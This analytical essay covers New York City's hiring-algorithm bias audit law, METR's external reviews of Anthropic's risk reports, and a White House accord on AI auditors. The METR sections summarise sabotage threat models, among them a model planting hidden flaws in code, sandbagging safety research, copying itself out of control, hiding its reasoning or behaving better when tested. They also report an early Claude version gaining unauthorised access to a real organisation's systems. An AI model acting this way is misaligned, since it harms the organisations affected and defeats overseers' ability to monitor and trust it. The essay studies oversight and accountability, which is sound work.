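The city's own rules illustrate the point with an imaginary tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are four of the 14 combined groups:

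| Group | Applicants | Share scoring above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 | 75% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The ratio for women as a whole is 0.82, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule, so the problem shows up only in the figures for combined groups and not in those by sex alone. Requiring figures for combined groups is one of the better features of the law.

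### What the ratio misses

The required calculations don't test validity, which is whether a tool's scores predict how well someone will do the job. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, nor does a high one prove that it works. Software that picked candidates by tossing a coin would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough sample, but it would be useless. Validity is especially worth knowing for a measure like a "culture fit" score.

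The audits also don't compare the software with human recruiters, and employers don't have to publish figures for the recruiters. If the recruiters who used to read the applications had a ratio of 0.60, software with a ratio of 0.75 might be an improvement.

The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A program that scores recorded interviews might reject people who stammer, and an audit could meet every requirement without detecting this. The tests also aren't designed to detect age bias, which was the issue in the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled. That case, settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants.

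A more technical problem is that the ratio does not reflect how many people were assessed, so a gap based on small numbers may be due to chance. In the first example, if the software treated men and women identically, chance would still produce a gap of at least 12 interviews between them a little less than one time in ten. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates as in that example, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would almost never produce the resulting gap.

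The problem is much worse in the "culture fit" example. If one of the three Pacific Islander men who scored above the median had scored below it, the group's rate would have dropped to 50% and its ratio to 0.67.

Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this is a poor safeguard against unreliable ratios because it depends on the group's share of the data, not its size. The four men are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to report a ratio for them. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is more than enough people for a reliable rate. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The employer still has to publish the group's size and rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

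Small groups can also distort every other group's results, because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. The more small groups an auditor compares, the more likely one of them is to have a very high rate by chance, which lowers every other ratio. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports an auditor's objection that analysts traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data.

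### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, they searched employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and, with Consumer Reports, emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

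Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Even among the 267 with openings in the city at the time, the students found only 14 audits and 12 notices.

These numbers don't establish that employers are widely breaking the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use such software, because it uses the software in a way the law doesn't cover, or because it is breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

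The definition of a covered tool causes much of the trouble, because it depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two employers buy the same program and both give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives the interview 35% and experience 25%, so the score counts for more than anything else and the employer needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and experience 20%. The score now only ties with the interview, so the employer doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule other evidence. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights or formally challenge the decision.

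Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed how that company hired without producing an audit.

The study mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. They searched only a few months after enforcement began.

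The published audits may make hiring software look better than it is. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for failing the four-fifths rule, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, fail it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though this may have been because it stopped using the tool.

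Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 gives an applicant's lawyer evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Publishing also gives the employer no protection, because the law sets no pass mark. The public audits are therefore a poor guide to how biased hiring software is in general.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the law well, between July 2023 and January 2024. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's draft rules, so they weren't neutral, and not every auditor they approached agreed to talk. Auditors earn money from the law, though, which makes their criticism of it more convincing. Most liked its aims, but few thought it worked well.

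Several auditors blamed the law's definition of the software it covers. Vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow that definition, and civil society groups had warned that employers could exempt themselves by saying they did not rely heavily on the software. Auditors also said that clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually build the software and hold much of the information about it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the information needed for the audit. Others found that confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer made it harder to get data.

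The data auditors did get was often poor. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and took this as proof that their software couldn't be biased. The department forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said some inferred them from people's names anyway. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

If an employer doesn't have enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no standards. Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose among real records, and one said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". The summary has to explain where the data came from, which may discourage crude manipulation, but readers can't check this against the records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly criticizes the rules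 for largely letting auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The interviewees disagreed about how independent auditors should be from their clients. Some thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice. Two pointed out that American law bars firms that audit public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services. Another found that working closely with clients improved their records, which made a better audit possible. Ethics boards face the same trade-off between access and independence, but a company being audited could avoid much of it by paying one firm to prepare its data and another to audit it.

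Some early audits appear to have been invalid. Interviewees said that employers had used their own staff as auditors and argued that another department counted as independent, but the rules disqualify auditors who have an employment relationship with the employer.

### Enforcement before and after 2025

The New York State Comptroller, who audits local government agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints and repeated some of its checks, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that offers bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

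The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

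The department asks anyone filing a complaint for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant may not know a tool was used unless the employer sends the required notice. An employer that ignores the notice rule therefore makes a complaint less likely, even with better phone routing.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had published the results. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office when making these decisions, although both were available. The 32 companies did not include any that used covered software and published nothing.

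In reply, the department cited its limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though it had no process for finding them without a complaint. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints, monitor the yearly deadlines and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

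*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducted them. The Comptroller's view that the law allows them is probably right, because the law lets the city go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first.

The department gained a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division in 2026, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients that November. The warning also says that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, can issue subpoenas and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade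 Commission, set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advised companies to list any hiring tools that the law might cover.

This makes it harder for the department to blame a lack of resources, as it has before. More staff could check the published audits properly, and the department could use subpoenas to find out how much weight an employer gives to a score. But Levine's priorities also include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, which affect far more New Yorkers, so hiring software may not get much of the new money.

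### The case for the law

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to be made before the others. Several said the law had given them a reason to talk to companies about AI they had never examined. Clients had to gather information about a system in one document, and their staff began to feel entitled to an opinion on how the company used AI. Auditors also sold training, legal advice and help managing data, some of which paid better than the audits.

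The law helped to create an auditing profession, though it does not yet have agreed standards. One firm, Eticas, collected and analysed audits done under the law and built software to automate compliance. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the problems their firm met, including the data requirements and the groups that the law leaves out. Legislators elsewhere can learn from these problems.

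Even a few published audits, all using the same formula, let outsiders find errors. The Comptroller could recheck the department's work only because companies had published their audits and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had collected them. Nobody outside Microsoft can recheck its sensitive-use reviews in this way.

These benefits go mostly to auditors, researchers and future legislators. Applicants can seldom find the audits, may have no alternative to the software if they do, and can't count on the employer to fix a bad result. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

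A pass mark for the audits would help, but it would also give employers another reason to claim that their tools aren't covered. A better first step would be to require every employer above a certain size to tell the city whether it uses software to assess applicants, and how much weight it gives the results. The city could publish the answers in one place and fine employers for false ones. Answering would probably take employers little effort, since 23 of them told Consumer Reports by email that the law didn't apply to them.

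## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

New York's auditors use a formula that the city prescribes, but nobody has a formula for the chance that an AI company will lose control of its own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead writes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose little danger. Since 2025 it has let METR, a nonprofit, check these arguments and publish an opinion. In all five of its reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, but in two it called the report's argument inadequate.

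### What METR does and who pays for it

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and split off in late 2023. Its money comes from donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR names foundations, private donors and the AI Security Institute among its supporters. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

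METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a lot of free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to bill for their models.

Much of METR's work is testing models. For example, it gives a model software tasks and measures how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. When METR reviews a risk report, it starts instead from the company's claims. It asks whether the evidence is complete, whether the reasoning holds and whether the conclusion is likely to be true. It may do this without ever running the model.

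A test covers only the abilities that someone thought to test, while reviewers can also consider questions that no single test settles, such as whether a model that behaves well when tested would behave well elsewhere. But their review depends on what the company has written down and is willing to show them.

### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report for practice, because its own safety policy might one day require one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden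 flaws in code, or copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic supported its argument with three general claims: Opus 4 was too unreliable for long and complex tasks, it couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each claim on its evidence and reasoning, and recorded whether METR agreed.

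Some of METR's objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that this was very weak evidence, because a model that is easily tricked can still be good at complex work. Anthropic had also argued that a model would seldom gain by pretending to be weak, since its developers would then trust it with less. METR thought a model might gain by misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

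The main disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could pursue a harmful aim without putting it into words. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but METR thought a model might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, and not very dangerous in a model with such limited abilities. It still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low.

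METR saw much more than the public could. Anthropic gave it the full report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. Key employees answered questions in writing and in calls. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its verdict would depend, though it couldn't publish the answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. This was sensible because a well-reasoned document can still leave out what a worried employee knows.

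Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report and asked METR to comment on the cuts, which gave readers an outside opinion on cuts they couldn't judge for themselves. The removed passages covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR found the cuts small and clearly marked, and considered them reasonable because the details would plausibly have helped competitors. It asked Anthropic to summarise the removed evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some of that information.

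The exchange also improved the report before anyone else read it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the faults. The published review therefore makes Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was. In its next two reviews, METR published separate opinions on the report as first submitted and on the revised version, and recommended that people read the first.

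### Sound conclusions and weak arguments

In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version and other private material. It also used its own measurements of the model and some preliminary results from tests it had not released (METR (2026)). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It mainly doubted Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, because a model may behave better when it realises it is being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

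METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened during a hacking test in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. The incident doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use. But neither METR nor the public could have known about the incident at the time of the remark, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

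The way Anthropic found the incident is an argument for outside review, because METR's involvement led to the discovery before METR had read anything. Anthropic's first search of test records had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could produce dangerous technology, including stronger AI, faster than people can prepare. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

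Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its earlier research had found people bad at giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger problem was that Anthropic considered only full automation in its argument, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaces the researchers.

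In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR also had non-public material from Anthropic, some of it from a previous review.

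Anthropic's conclusion about the model's danger was reassuring and probably right, but the company did not have good grounds for it. This raised doubts about whether Anthropic could assess danger reliably. That ability matters more as models become more capable, since a company that reasons badly about a weak model may do the same about a strong one.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. They concern what the models could do unnoticed, whether training has given them harmful tendencies, and whether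 safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, though Claude is hardly an independent reviewer.

METR published its opinion on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

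The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict. If good training had kept the risk low, Anthropic might use the same training on its next model and expect some of the same protection. But METR judged the risk low because the model can't do much harm, so Anthropic will need a new argument as soon as it has a model that can. METR had given a similar reason in 2025, when it thought that hidden misaligned reasoning in Opus 4 wouldn't lead to much sabotage.

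Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some small changes after hearing from Anthropic, mostly to wording and clarity, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that none of their conclusions changed. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers who want their work published may soften it in advance. This review is blunt and shows little sign of that. But readers know about the veto only because METR disclosed it, and if Anthropic had blocked the review, they might never have learned of the review at all.

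### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The other document reviews the section on automated research in the August risk report.

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees' hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased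 models and that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given access to them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

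The measured part of this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR's main analysis found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With a speed-up of 1.9 times, a score that had been rising by 10 points a year would rise by 19.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the test questions. Other assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

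When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It was very uncertain, though, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

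In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them, and most of the ideas may fail.

AP (2026) summed up the assessment by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. This is a fair version of METR's central estimate, but it makes the figure sound much firmer than METR thought it was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite the uncertainty, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

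### A private report less certain than the public one

For the companion review, METR could read both the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

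Both phrases are compatible with 1.97, so the public version wasn't false. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. No one who had only the public report could have noticed the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if the company recognises it early, and METR published this assessment in November, nearly four months later.

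### Who controls the evidence

METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic removed what METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to cut confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

The terms gave METR the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other gaps where they occurred in the text. Some gaps were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

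In 2025 Anthropic made cuts to its own report that METR judged small and reasonable. In November 2026 Anthropic made large cuts to METR's findings. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The missing evidence matters because defensible analyses of the published test scores range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR estimated roughly a doubling, partly because of what it saw inside the company, and even that had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert can redo the calculation with the scores but can't check whether METR interpreted the rest correctly.

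Anthropic has a better excuse for secrecy than most companies, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much the company redacted for safety and how much for profit.

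METR has also worked under other terms, in a pilot in February and March 2026 that assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. Reviewers gain a lot from having their own lawyers during negotiations, because a heavily redacted report can look complete if the agreement doesn't give them the right to disclose redactions.

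### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. That month Anthropic also signed a White House accord pledging to use outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team this employee-like access.

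EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic still had a veto over the review of 20 October because that review, though published five days after the announcement, came under the older terms.

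Anthropic explains its reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see that material can share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic hopes to help them understand its systems as well as it does.

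A reviewer who sees only a finished report has to guess what the company left out. Continuing access should help, because someone who works in the same building can hear about a strange result the week it happens and ask the engineer who saw it. METR can also judge more easily whether Anthropic's description of a safeguard matches what staff do.

However, six people who spend every day among Anthropic's researchers could take on their attitudes, as risk staff at banks have done. METR could reduce this danger by rotating the team and having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic check its drafts.

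Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her employer may become an evaluator, but she has a point about repeatable tests, since redactions make it hard for others to repeat METR's work.

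### The dispute over METR's independence

In the same announcement, Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in assessing advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. It says they also need independence, meaning that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had answered no a month earlier. Gyges starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some people from those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated a client's employees would normally have a conflict of interest, as might one whose bosses had such ties to the client's managers. Gyges suspects that METR would have to recuse itself if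 it applied that standard to everyone who deals with Anthropic.

Gyges also points to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. METR accepts tokens from Anthropic, which are the company's main product and may be worth millions of dollars. METR split off from an organisation that Coefficient Giving used to fund. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of work on AI risk, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 report that METR reviewed. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges thinks the money was probably meant for METR all along but concedes that there is no proof.

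METR's policies address part of this concern. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from their employees, which rules out the most obvious way to buy a favourable review. With $71 million in commitments, it should also be less dependent on any single funder than it was. The indirect links are harder to assess. METR's page of supporters lists neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though it doesn't claim to be complete. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and the admission that Gyges quotes is an example. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the reviewer more independent.

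The tokens are a problem under Anthropic's own criteria because they seem to create some operational dependence. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluating models, so losing them would presumably hurt its other work. METR could use some of the money it now has to pay the normal price for any tokens it doesn't need for the review itself.

Gyges also argues that METR is far too small. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of those 35 evaluate models. This underestimates METR, whose website lists 25 technical staff. But the largest review so far used the equivalent of two and a half people, and the October review had three authors. Teams that small can check an argument, question the people who wrote it and follow up a few suspicions, but they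 can't watch everything a company as large as Anthropic does.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges finds the comparison indefensible, and it is a poor one. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't remove the supervisor for writing something unwelcome. METR can't block a model or fine Anthropic, and no law requires Anthropic to keep working with METR. Gyges writes that METR's staff must know Anthropic can throw them out if they don't "play nice".

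If Anthropic did so, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has advertised the arrangement. That gives METR some protection, much like the power to resign that Axon's advisers had, but it too can be used only once. Anthropic could strengthen this protection by signing a multi-year contract that it can't end because of a finding.

METR's record gives mixed evidence about its independence. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews, which could mean that it is a friendly reviewer, or that it is an honest one and the risk really was low. The details fit honesty better, because a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to point out a miscounted survey answer, call the company's case far from adequate or suggest that its models had crossed a warning threshold. But none of those criticisms forced Anthropic to delay anything, so a conclusion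 that the risk is high would be a harder test.

Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR should accept, since the cost would be small compared with $71 million, and a clean result would be worth more than any statement METR can make about itself. If the review found problems, METR could at least keep the people with the closest ties off its reviews of Anthropic.

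### Public evidence or trusted judgement

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people have begun to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before there is much to verify. This problem would remain even if METR were perfectly independent. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, six weeks before the redacted assessment came out.

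Cotra argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a profit is and how to measure it, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. It is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

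When methods are this immature, two competent reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, as members of METR's own team did over the speed-up. Publishing only the reviewers' verdict hides the part of the work that other researchers most need to examine, and Cotra warns that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants were able to develop their standards partly because many of them could argue over the same kinds of evidence.

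The November redactions prevent outsiders from correcting METR's mistakes, which is a stronger objection to them than any doubt about METR's honesty. Even staff with no ties to Anthropic could have misread an ambiguous internal measurement. By contrast, METR's criticism of the February survey helps anyone who wants to design a better one, because METR explained exactly what was wrong.

Publishing everything isn't realistic, because some details would help people misuse a model or help competitors speed up, and Anthropic would probably respond to such a rule by showing reviewers less. As a compromise, Anthropic could let a second group of reviewers, with different friends and funders, see the same evidence and say whether it agrees with METR. It could also put an expiry date on each redaction. A measurement from a model in development in October 2026 may be very useful to a competitor that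 winter but of little use to one two years later, when other researchers could still use it to check whether METR had been right.

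## The White House accord and the question of who may audit AI companies

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and can end the arrangement at any time. In September 2026 Anthropic and five other companies promised the White House that each would have an outsider assess its safety controls. The accord they signed doesn't settle who is qualified, what the outsider may see or who should pay, although auditors in other fields have long had rules on all three.

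### What the six companies promised

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The title reflects an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

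According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
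2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Name an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

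The accord's approach resembles the three lines of defence common in finance. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place. For example, OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic had METR. Companies with neither kind of oversight would probably have to change the most under the accord.

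The companies set no dates until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each then agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitment involving directors is weaker, because the companies only "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

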